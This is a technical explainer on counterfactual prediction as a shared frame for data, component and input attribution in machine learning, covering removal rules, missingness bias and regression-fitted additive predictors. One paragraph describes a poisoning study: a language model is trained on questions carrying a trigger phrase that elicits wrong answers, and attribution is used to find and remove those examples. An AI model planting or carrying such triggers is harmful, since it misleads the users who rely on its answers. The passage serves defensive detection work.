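# Counterfactual prediction as a common frame for data, component and input attribution

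## What does it mean for an attribution to predict a counterfactual?

An attribution method takes something a machine learning model did, such as labelling a photograph "horse" or writing a particular sentence, and gives a score to each thing that may have contributed to it. Data attribution scores the examples the model learned from, and component attribution scores the model's internal parts. Input attribution, which many papers call feature attribution, scores parts of the input, such as the sentences of a prompt.

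A model in this sense is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a training set, which is a collection of examples such as photographs with their correct labels. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures often used in this literature, has 50,000 training images. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model turns new inputs into outputs.

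Components are groups of parameters that do a job together. A common component in image models is the convolution filter, a small grid of weights that slides across a picture and responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Language models have attention heads, which control how much information each token (a word or piece of a word) takes from the tokens before it. Researchers choose how finely to divide a model. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, counted 2,306 convolution filters in a small image classifier. In a larger one, they treated each row of a weight matrix as a component and got 82,944.

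Attributing an output requires first reducing it to a single number, using a rule called the output function. For classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the correct-class margin, which is the model's raw score for the right class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. The margin is positive when the model is right, and its size shows by how much. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) prefers the margin to a right-or-wrong indicator, partly because the indicator doesn't capture the model's confidence. For language models, the output function is usually the probability of the response the model gave, often on a logarithmic scale.

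The choice matters because the scores describe effects on that number only. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Attribution for the first sentence would probably identify the passage of the prompt that mentions the birth year. Attribution for the second might identify nothing, even though the same passage supports it, because the model can work out the age from the sentence it has just written.

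### One form for three kinds of attribution

Call the things that receive credit units, and number them 1 to $n$. A mask $v$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with $v_i = 1$ if unit $i$ stays and $v_i = 0$ if it goes. Removing the chosen units and measuring the output function again is an ablation, and $f(v)$ is the measured result. An additive predictor estimates that result without running the ablation:

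$g(v) = b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n$

The base $b$ is the predicted output with every unit removed. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution score of unit $i$, the amount its presence adds to the predicted output regardless of which other units are present. A negative score means the unit lowers the output.

The measured result $f(v)$ is a counterfactual, the output that would have been produced if some of the units had been missing. Researchers can measure any single counterfactual by running the ablation, but a model with 2,306 filters has $2^{2306}$ possible masks, far too many to run. They therefore fit the predictor's coefficients to the few masks they can run and use the predictor to estimate the results for the rest.

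The table sets out what the mask refers to in three papers, one for each kind of attribution.

| Kind | Unit | What $v_i = 0$ means | What $f(v)$ measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A training image | Train a new model without the image | The new model's margin on one chosen picture | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Component | A convolution filter | Set the filter's weights to zero | The altered model's margin on one chosen picture | Shah and colleagues |
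| Input | A sentence of background text in a prompt | Delete the sentence | The probability of the original response | Cohen-Wang and colleagues |

This form predates all three. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which describes a text by which of its words are present, or an image by which of its patches are greyed out. LIME fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that the same type of linear predictor has since been used to attribute outputs to training examples, input features, model internals and passages in a prompt.

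This uniformity partly reflects the habits of one laboratory, since Aleksander Mądry of MIT co-wrote every paper in the table. But the description has also spread. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) define all three kinds of attribution as ablation and apply one family of algorithms to all of them. They cite the datamodels paper, so they did not arrive at the description independently.

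The rows of the table differ in a way the notation doesn't show. Deleting a sentence leaves the trained model unchanged and zeroing a filter alters it, but removing a training image means training another model. Training involves chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, so $f(v)$ varies from run to run even when the mask stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe their predictors as being about the class of models that a given learning algorithm tends to produce, whereas a component score is about one particular trained model.

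Shah and colleagues point out that a model's own computation is already a complete answer to how its components combine to yield its output. That answer is correct but useless, because it is as complicated as the thing it was supposed to clarify. They want a function simple enough to read, and they judge it by how well it predicts counterfactuals. They reason that someone who understands how the components shape an output should be able to estimate how that output would change without some of them.

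### A worked example

Suppose three units have scores 2, 1 and −0.5, and the base is 0.5. Removing only unit 2 gives the mask (1, 0, 1) and a prediction of 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.0. If the measured output after the ablation is 1.8, the prediction was too high by 0.2.

The arithmetic is the same whether the units are training images, filters or sentences. The gap may arise because the units interact, so that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If the units are training images, the gap may also come from training noise, and another run with a different random seed might have measured 2.1.

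The same mask also shows unit 2's leave-one-out effect, which is a simpler quantity. Suppose the measured output with all three units in place is 3.0, as predicted. Removing unit 2 alone then lowers the output by 1.2, but the unit's score is 1. The two numbers can differ because the leave-one-out effect describes a single removal from the full set, while the score is used to predict the output under every mask, including those that also remove unit 1 or unit 3.

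Suppose the attribution method had given only a ranking, with unit 1 mattering most, then unit 2, then unit 3. A measurement of 1.8 could not contradict this ranking, because a ranking does not predict a number. Scores of 1.2, 1 and 0.5 with the same base give the same ranking as the original scores, but they predict 2.2 for the mask above, which is twice as far from the measurement as the original prediction. The ranking also does not determine which groups of units matter more. The original scores predict a higher output for unit 1 alone than for units 2 and 3 together (2.5 against 1.0), while the alternative scores predict a lower one (1.7 against 2.0).

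A ranking can be tested to some extent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also remove the highest-ranked sentences from a prompt, measure how far the log-probability of the response falls, and rate the method that causes the larger fall as better. But using this test means defining an important sentence as one whose removal lowers that log-probability, which is already a counterfactual definition. The test also shows only which of two methods found the more influential sentences, not how far off either would be if a different set of sentences were removed.

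The additive form can work well on a real response. In one example, *ContextCite* has the language model Llama-3-8B answer a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, then fits a predictor to 32 random ablations, with the output function on a logarithmic scale. The predictions, plotted against the measured outputs, form four clusters, depending on whether the mask keeps both of two influential sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both sentences lowers the output by about as much as the two separate removals added together. Nothing guarantees this result, and Shah and colleagues say it is unclear why a plain sum should describe a network whose parts interact in highly non-linear ways. They treat this as an empirical question.

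Explanations that aren't numerical scores can also be tested by whether they help predict counterfactuals. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) edited prompts and asked AI agents to predict how each edit would affect a language model's behaviour. Agents that had interpretability tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. Judging the tools' explanations by plausibility would probably not have revealed this weakness.

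### Attribution without prediction

Much attribution work has aims other than predicting counterfactuals. In the reading-group slides *Data Attribution*, Cherian distinguishes corroborative, game-theoretic and predictive attribution. The 2024 ICML tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale* covers the predictive kind, as does the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data*, where Park (2024) states the goal as characterising a model's behaviour as a function of its training data.

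*ContextCite* distinguishes corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused the model to make the statement. The two can give different results when a model misreads its prompt and makes a false statement. A corroborative method may find nothing to cite, because no source supports the statement. A contributive method should find the sentence that the model misread, since deleting that sentence would make the false statement less likely.

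Game-theoretic attribution starts from rules of fair division. The best-known version, the Shapley value, averages the difference a unit makes to the output over the groups it could join. It gives equal credit to interchangeable units and none to a unit that never changes the output. Shapley values add up to the difference between the output with all units and the output with none. Putting them into the formula for $g(v)$, with the output for no units as the base, therefore gives exact predictions for those two masks. The fairness rules don't guarantee accurate predictions for the masks in between, so those predictions still need testing.

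### Shared techniques and shared targets

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest argument for treating the three kinds of attribution as one subject. It argues that the three research communities in its title developed similar methods in parallel, under different names, and that these methods differ mainly in perspective and share three techniques. Perturbation changes some units and measures what happens. Gradient methods use calculus to estimate how the output responds to small changes, without running the ablations. Linear approximation fits a weighted sum such as $g(v)$. The NeurIPS tutorial *Explain AI Models*, from later in 2025, repeats the claim.

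Zhang and colleagues' main exhibit is a table that compares eight finer-grained techniques across the three kinds of attribution. Of its 24 cells, 21 contain at least one published method. The Shapley value and linear approximation appear in all three columns. The linear methods include LIME for inputs, datamodels for training examples, and COAR, by Shah and colleagues, for components. Two of the three empty cells are in component attribution, one for game-theoretic rules other than Shapley's and one for second-order gradients, which capture how the effect of one change depends on another. Zhang and colleagues suggest both as research projects.

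They are less hopeful about the remaining empty cell, mask learning for training data. Mask learning optimises the mask itself, for example by searching for a small set of units that preserves the output. For training data, this would require learning a mask with one entry per training example jointly with a model that has not yet been trained, which they judge infeasible. The obstacle is mainly that removing a training example means training the model without it, rather than a limit of the technique.

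Saying that attribution methods share techniques is a weaker claim than saying they share a prediction target. Zhang and colleagues define an attribution function as one that assigns a score to each unit for a given output, but leave open which measurement the scores should match. In *Datamodels* and in the work of Shah and colleagues, the function takes a mask and returns a predicted output, which can be wrong. Methods that share a technique may still estimate different quantities. For example, the gradient of an output with respect to a pixel estimates the effect of slightly changing the pixel's brightness, not of deleting it. The same quantity can also be estimated with different techniques. Influence functions rely on gradients and leave-one-out retraining does not, but, as Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, influence functions approximate leave-one-out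 retraining.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to identifying a common target when they discuss Han and others (2022), who showed that eight input attribution methods all fit a simple function to the model's behaviour around one input. The methods differ in how they measure error and how they alter the input, from adding infinitesimal noise to removing whole features, so they do not all predict the same thing. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that Han and others' result extends to data and component attribution. For data attribution, however, the function they propose to approximate gives the model's weights, not its output.

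Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that the three fields have gained from developing separately and will continue to, because each has its own purposes and natural comparisons. Someone using data attribution to select a small training set wants to know whether it beats other selection methods. Someone using component attribution to shrink a network will compare it with pruning methods, which remove parts the network can do without. Zhang and colleagues reply that this view does not strongly oppose theirs, and that unification can inspire new research. The reply is fair, but most of the benefits they list are possibilities for future work. In October 2025, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still described input and data attribution as extensively studied in isolation, with comparatively little research on integrating them.

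A harder objection is that different communities mean different things by attribution, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe. Zhang and colleagues count this as agreement with their own position because it concerns definitions and not separate methods. That seems hasty, because if the definitions differ, the measurements that would show a score to be wrong may differ too, and common mathematics does not remove that difference. For example, retraining a model without an image and setting a filter's weights to zero both put a 0 in the mask, but they are not obviously the same operation.

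## What counts as removing a training example, a component or part of an input?

A mask lists the units to remove but doesn't specify how to remove them. That requires a removal rule, the exact procedure that counts as removing a unit. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. To find out how much a classifier's label depends on the owner, a researcher would set the owner's entry in the mask to 0 and measure the output again. But many classifiers need a full rectangle of pixels, so the researcher has to fill the owner's region with something. Black, random noise and a blurred copy of the region are common choices, and each gives the classifier a different picture. Until the researcher picks one, $f(v)$ has no value for that mask, so a prediction of it can't be right or wrong.

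### Rules for training examples

The most literal way to remove training examples is to train a new model from scratch without them. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on random subsets containing 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the training images. With optimised code, training one network on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on a single graphics processor, and they trained 300,000 of these. They used each network to take a measurement for every picture they wanted to explain, so they didn't have to train separate networks for each picture.

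This rule measures an example's effect within a smaller training set than the original. An image might matter more when half of the similar images are also missing. Ilyas and colleagues treated the subset size as a choice and found that the most useful size varied with the setting.

Retraining is partly random, so *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits each measured output into noise from the training run and an expected value, which is the only part an attribution can predict.

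*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes training examples by setting their weights to 0, where each weight multiplies an example's contribution to the training loss. It repeats the same training run with the same starting parameters and order of examples, so any change in the output must come from the data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule.

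Fixing the run changes the question from how a new model would turn out on average to how one particular model would have turned out. Ilyas and Engstrom note that a perfect answer for individual models would also give the average, since a researcher could repeat the calculation for many seeds. Knowing the average isn't enough to work out how a particular model would have turned out.

Retraining without an example also differs from giving it a weight of 0 in how it affects the small batches that training processes. When researchers retrain on a subset, the remaining examples fill the batches, whereas an example with a weight of 0 keeps its place in its batch and contributes nothing. Ilyas and Engstrom warn that, under many standard training routines, the output can respond erratically to a slight change in one example's weight, so even a repeatable, exact answer about one run may not hold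 for the next.

Averaging over seeds is a compromise that requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to test the effect of removing just 50 examples, one at a time, from a small language model's training set. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and order of examples, so that chance affected both sides of each comparison similarly. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the whole distribution of possible models as the outcome. Removing an example might then matter even if the average output stays the same, because the output becomes more variable.

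### Rules for components

Later layers of a network need some number from every component, so a researcher who disables a component has to supply a replacement. The replacement usually stands in for the component's activation, the value it computes for a particular input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the common options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
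- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its activation on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on a matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.

One way to remove a component is to set its output to zero, which is called zero ablation, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can therefore disturb others that are relevant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, a reduced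 model had to keep more of its components to perform well under zero ablation.

Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal values but remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve what is constant. If every reference input is an English sentence of the same pattern, the replacement keeps whatever the component contributes to processing English in general. This is useful for isolating a narrow task, but it makes the reference set part of the removal rule, so a different set can give the same component a different score.

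A researcher can also edit the weights, as Shah and colleagues do. For a filter without a constant term, setting all the weights to zero has the same effect as setting its output to zero. Editing weights differs from replacing activations when the replacement depends on the input, because a replacement activation can come from another picture, while a change to the weights applies to every picture.

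*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that replacing a component's activation and zeroing its weights can lead to different conclusions about whether the component matters. Suppose a model's decision depends on the sign of the sum of two components' contributions, and each component contributes −1 on one input and +4 on another. On the first input the sum is −2. Replacing one component's activation with its value from the second input changes the sum to −1 + 4 = 3 and reverses the decision. Zeroing that component's weights instead changes the sum to −1, which leaves the decision the same. Both calculations are correct, but only the replacement suggests that the component matters to the decision.

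### Rules for inputs

Deleting a sentence from a text removes it from the input, but also shifts every later word to an earlier position, and language models use position. It may also leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Replacing each removed word with a placeholder instead keeps the length the same, but fills the text with a string that the model rarely or never saw in training.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, remove tokens inside the model instead. An attention head normally takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it can read. They multiply token $j$'s weight in that average by a number $\chi_j$ between 0 and 1:

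$o_t = \dfrac{\sum_j \chi_j \, e^{a_{tj}} u_j}{\sum_j \chi_j \, e^{a_{tj}}}$

Here $o_t$ is the head's output at position $t$, $u_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $a_{tj}$ is the attention score, which sets how much of that information enters the output. The head works as usual when $\chi_j = 1$. Setting $\chi_j = 0$ in every head and layer removes the token from both sums, which gives exactly the same result as deleting the token while the others keep their original positions. Values between 0 and 1 remove the token partially, which has no counterpart in ordinary text. Liaw and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to define partial removal for prompts.

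The equivalent of deleting part of an image depends on the model's architecture. A convolutional network slides its filters across the whole image and can't skip a missing region. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and treats each one as a token, so a researcher can leave some tokens out. Blurring works with either architecture but removes only fine detail, leaving broad shapes and colours.

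### Lost information and the shock of the intervention

A trained network works reliably only on the kinds of inputs and internal values that occurred in training. Zeroing a filter or blacking out an image patch can push it outside that range. The measured change in output then reflects both the missing information and the network's reaction to unfamiliar values.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark headed "Ablation is not removal". They write that setting weights to zero shifts the activations away from their usual distribution rather than taking a component out of the network, and they define their task as predicting the resulting change in output. This definition keeps the task coherent, but accurate predictions can't then justify the removal rule. A predictor could forecast the effects of zeroing a component's weights perfectly without showing what the component did in the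 intact network.

Jain and colleagues removed patches from photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. They blacked out the patches for a convolutional network and dropped the corresponding tokens for a vision transformer. As the black area grew, the convolutional network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, which the loss of information would not explain. The transformer mostly kept its original predictions.

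Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias, and it carries over into attribution scores. They ran LIME with eight different colours, instead of the usual grey, for the regions it switches off. For the convolutional network, the top-ranked regions under two colours agreed hardly more than random regions would. The usual check on such scores, removing the top-ranked regions, also failed. It changed the network's answer about as often as removing random regions did, because the black squares themselves caused most of the changes in both cases.

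In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan and left the tumour visible. A classifier that had correctly detected the tumour in the original scan labelled the altered one "healthy". The classifier was a vision transformer, so this architecture alone does not prevent such errors if the researcher still blacks out patches.

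One remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts missing, so that such inputs are no longer unusual for it. Jain and colleagues take this idea from the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and others (2018). When they retrained the convolutional network on pictures with half of the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable. Retraining made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens. But the scores then describe the retrained network, which may rely on different parts of the picture than the original network did.

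Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear adjustment that brings its outputs on ablated inputs closer to its outputs on the intact ones. This often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. However, they measure bias as the change in how often the model predicts each class, and some of that change may be legitimate. For example, if the ablation hides the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction. They also found that built-in support for missing values doesn't guarantee neutrality, since it increased a decision-tree model's bias on two tabular medical datasets.

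For components, Li and Janson try to separate the two effects directly. Replacing an activation can delete information about the current input, and it can also "spoof" later layers by inserting false or contradictory information. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the activation with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M(X; a),\, M(X))\big]$

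$M(X)$ is the model's normal output on input $X$, $M(X; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at the value $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs. If the replacement value is drawn at random without regard to the input, the average $L$ is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the average $L$ for the best constant. This applies to zero, mean and resample ablation, which all ignore the input.

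Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on the language model GPT-2-small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They attribute the excess entirely to spoofing. If they are right, spoofing caused most of the damage that the three older methods measured on this task.

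The best constant holds no information about the particular sentence, but Li and Janson tune it to the task, so it may preserve some of what the component does for the task in general. Choosing the constant that does the least damage makes sense when the output function is an average loss. It makes less sense when the aim is to explain the margin on a single picture, because removing a component may legitimately raise or lower that margin.

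Not every departure from normal values distorts the result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such departures across a wide range of interventions. It distinguishes harmless ones, which don't affect later computation, from pernicious ones, which trigger mechanisms the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that distance from normal activations can't separate the two, because it is large in both cases. A large distance is therefore a reason to check a measurement, but it doesn't prove the measurement wrong.

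### Why retraining on a subset mostly avoids the shock

A model trained on fewer examples is still an ordinary trained model. All its parameters could adjust to the remaining data, no part of the network is blank or mismatched with the rest, and the image it classifies is intact. Even a model trained without any images of horses is working normally when it labels a horse as a deer.

The adjustment makes scores harder to interpret, because other examples can compensate for a missing one. If two training images are nearly identical, removing either may change nothing, although removing both would. A score near zero then means that the model would have turned out about the same without the image, but the image may still have influenced the existing model's training. This is less of a problem when zeroing a filter, because the other filters' weights stay fixed.

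The results of retraining also depend partly on chance. Retraining is feasible for small image classifiers, but *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as often prohibitively expensive for large language models. Without it, researchers have no direct measurement to compare their scores against.

### The counterfactual in three parts

Li and colleagues start from the fact that methods for scoring training examples often rank the same examples differently. Researchers usually blame approximation error. Li and colleagues argue that the methods may instead be answering different questions, and that a well-posed question has three parts. The behaviour $B$ is the number to explain, which is the output function. The intervention $P$ is what happens to the training example, such as removing it or increasing its weight. The training process $T$ turns that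 intervention into a new model, for instance by full retraining or by one small update. The influence of example $k$ on the output for an input $q$ is then

$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\big]$

where $\theta$ stands for the original model's parameters and $\theta_k$ for those that $T$ produces after the intervention on example $k$.

To avoid approximation error, the test used a model simple enough for the answers to be computed exactly. The model was logistic regression, a linear classifier whose training has a single best solution, and the data were 20,000 small pictures of clothing. The test changed one part of the question at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0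 means no relation.

| Part changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and ordinary (hard) margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss and the correct class's raw score | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and a tiny increase in weight (0.00001) | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and a large increase in weight (0.1) | 0.771 | 59% |
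| Training process | One update step and five | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | One update step and full re-optimisation, estimated for a tiny change in weight | 0.043 | 38% |

The agreement in the first row is perfect because the soft margin, a smoothed version of the margin, always rises when the loss falls. The two therefore rank single removals in the same order. The matching order is guaranteed only when each removal leads to one definite model, and averaging over seeds can change it. The guarantee also covers only rankings, so scores that add up well for one output function may add up badly for the other.

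The last row shows the most dramatic difference but is the hardest to interpret. It compares a real update with a linear estimate of re-optimisation, to which Li and colleagues added a stabilising term, so some of the disagreement may come from the estimate. The rows on behaviour are better evidence because they compare changes that were both computed exactly. The raw score ignores what happens to the competing classes, which is enough to explain why it favours different examples.

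Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The results for behaviour and training process were similar, but removal and increased weight gave unrelated rankings, with τ at −0.05 and 0.06. They count this as the same pattern. But the two interventions agreed on whether an example helped or hurt in only 5% and 11% of cases, far less than expected by chance. That looks more like a shift common to all the examples than a difference in what the two interventions measure.

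The choice of behaviour also affected how well harmful training examples could be found. Li and colleagues trained a language model on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They used an existing method, TracIn, to look for the harmful examples. When they scored examples by their effect on the answer token, 95% of the top-ranked 5% were harmful, compared with 57% when they used the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 10% ranked by the answer token and retraining cut the rate of triggered wrong answers from 81% to 5%.

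### Does the same specification fit components and inputs?

The first two parts apply easily to components. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) names three choices that studies of components often leave implicit: the metric, the replacement value and the reference distribution. The metric is the behaviour, and the other two describe the intervention. Li and Janson in effect varied only the intervention when they compared each replacement rule's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. The choice of replacement can therefore change the ranking of components, much as the choice of behaviour changes the ranking of training examples.

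The training process has no obvious counterpart for components and inputs, because zeroing a filter or deleting a sentence involves no training. The third part of the specification can cover these cases too if it states more broadly what may adjust after the intervention. When researchers retrain on a subset, every parameter may adjust. When they ablate a component or part of an input, the remaining parameters stay fixed and the network only recalculates its activations. Jain and colleagues changed this part of the specification in their retraining experiment. They kept the same black patches but let the network adapt to them, and much of the instability went away. The broader specification also shows where the off-distribution problem arises, which is when an intervention is abrupt and the parameters can't adjust to it.

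Li and colleagues define an intervention for each example separately, but $f(v)$ requires a rule for every combination of units. The combined rule is obvious for deletion and zeroing, but not for optimal ablation, since the best constant for one component may depend on which others are missing.

The table compares the main rules. The compute listed is for measuring one mask and excludes fitting a predictor. A forward pass is one run of the trained model on an input.

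| Kind | Removal rule | Cost per measurement | Randomness | Distance from normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Retrain from scratch on a subset | One training run, shared by all the outputs to explain | Varies with the seed | Small: an ordinary model trained on less data |
| Data | Set weights to 0 in one fixed run | One training run, shared in the same way | None if everything else is fixed | Small: some batches have fewer active examples |
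| Data | Retrain and average over seeds | One training run per seed | Falls as the number of seeds grows | Small |
| Component | Set weights or activations to zero | One forward pass | None | Often large |
| Component | Use the mean activation | One forward pass, after computing the mean | None once the reference set is fixed | Usually smaller than with zero |
| Component | Use an activation from another input | One forward pass per draw | Varies with the input drawn | Each value is normal, but the combination may not be |
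| Component | Use the optimal constant | One forward pass, after an optimisation | Little, from the optimisation | Least average damage of any replacement that ignores the input |
| Input | Delete text | One forward pass | None | Usually small, if the remaining text still makes sense |
| Input | Insert placeholder words or black patches | One forward pass | None | Often large |
| Input | Blur a region | One forward pass | None | Depends on the blur, which also leaves some information in place |
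| Input | Drop image tokens or mask attention fully | One forward pass | None | Small in the vision transformer that Jain and colleagues tested |

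## How are additive predictors fitted from measured ablations?

Once a researcher has chosen a removal rule, $f(v)$ has a value for every mask, and estimating the scores becomes a regression problem, which means fitting a formula to a sample of measurements. People who work with slow computer simulations have long run them at a limited number of settings, fitted a simple formula to the results and used that formula, called a surrogate model, in place of further runs. Ilyas and colleagues describe datamodels as an application of this technique, with the training of a neural network in place of the simulation.

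### The common algorithm

The procedure is almost the same for training examples, components and parts of an input:

1. Choose the units, the output function and the removal rule.
2. Draw $m$ random masks, for example by tossing a coin for each unit.
3. Carry out each ablation and measure the output.
4. Find the base $b$ and the scores $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that bring the predictions as close as possible to the measurements.
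5. Check the predictions on masks that played no part in the fit, and read off $w_i$ as the score of unit $i$.

Step 4 minimises

$\dfrac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(b + w_1v_1^{(j)} + \dots + w_nv_n^{(j)} - f(v^{(j)})\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$

where $v^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th mask. The first part is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is an optional penalty on the size of the scores. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and the method is ordinary least squares. With a positive $\lambda$ it is the lasso, which gives a unit a non-zero score only if doing so reduces the error by more than the penalty costs. Most scores then come out as exactly zero. A researcher can choose $\lambda$ by trying several values and seeing which one best predicts a separate set of masks.

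If a coin toss decides whether each unit stays, and there are enough masks, the unpenalised score is the average output over the masks that keep the unit minus the average output over the masks that drop it. Suppose two sentences of a prompt state the same fact, and the output is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1 over the masks that keep the first sentence and 0.5 over the masks that drop it, since half of those keep the second. The first sentence's score is therefore 0.5. Its leave-one-out effect is 0, because the second sentence remains when only the first is removed.

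*Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that a regression over all possible masks, weighted equally, gives exactly the Banzhaf value, which is the game-theoretic average of the difference a unit makes over every combination of the other units. Kernel SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gets Shapley values from the same kind of regression by weighting the masks differently. With 98 units, the masks that keep exactly one unit carry about 25 times as much total weight as the masks that keep 49. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the choice of masks and weights, as well as on the removal rule. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings on prompts. Removing the sentences that scored highest under equal weighting lowered the log-probability of the response more than removing those that scored highest under Kernel SHAP's weighting, especially when the fits used only a few ablations.

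LIME used this algorithm on words and image patches in 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues give more weight to masks that leave most of the input in place, so the formula only has to describe the classifier's behaviour near that input. They use the lasso to select a fixed number of units, such as ten patches, then refit those units' scores without the penalty. With 5,000 masks, a laptop could explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction from an image network of the time took about ten minutes.

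Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that the choice of units limits what the scores can explain. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches won't show why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. And if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no accurate weighted sum. They suggest estimating the weighted sum's accuracy on the sampled masks and reporting it with the explanation.

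### Three designs side by side

Datamodels (2022), COAR (2024) and ContextCite (2024) each apply the algorithm to a different kind of unit. All three weight every mask equally, but they differ greatly in the number of measurements they make per unit.

| Study | Units | Masks | Masks per unit | Share of units kept | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training images | 300,000 | 6 | 50% | Lasso |
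| COAR, small CIFAR-10 network | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 22 | 90% | Least squares |
| COAR, larger ImageNet network | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 4.4 | 95% | Least squares |
| COAR, ImageNet vision transformer | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 200,000 | 2.4 | 95% | Least squares |
| ContextCite, question about Antarctica | 98 sentences | 32 | 0.33 | 50% on average | Lasso |

For datamodels, each measurement is a training run. Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 networks a day, each on half the data, using a machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, the 300,000 networks in the table would take about a week. They used the same networks to fit a separate predictor, with 50,000 scores, for the margin on each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images. For each training image, they used only the networks that had not trained on it. They wrote their own lasso software because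 existing software was too slow or needed too much memory for regressions of this size.

In COAR, Shah and colleagues repeatedly zero a random subset of a network's components, 10% in the small CIFAR-10 network and 5% in the two ImageNet networks, then fit the margin by least squares. Each measurement is a single forward pass on one picture, so explaining another picture with the CIFAR-10 network takes another 50,000 passes.

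ContextCite also measures each ablation with a forward pass. It fits its regression to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logit of the probability $p$ of the original response, because a weighted sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and the logit has no upper or lower limit. With 32 ablations, an attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The passes can run in parallel, and the same set can be used to attribute every statement in the response.

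### How accurate were the predictions?

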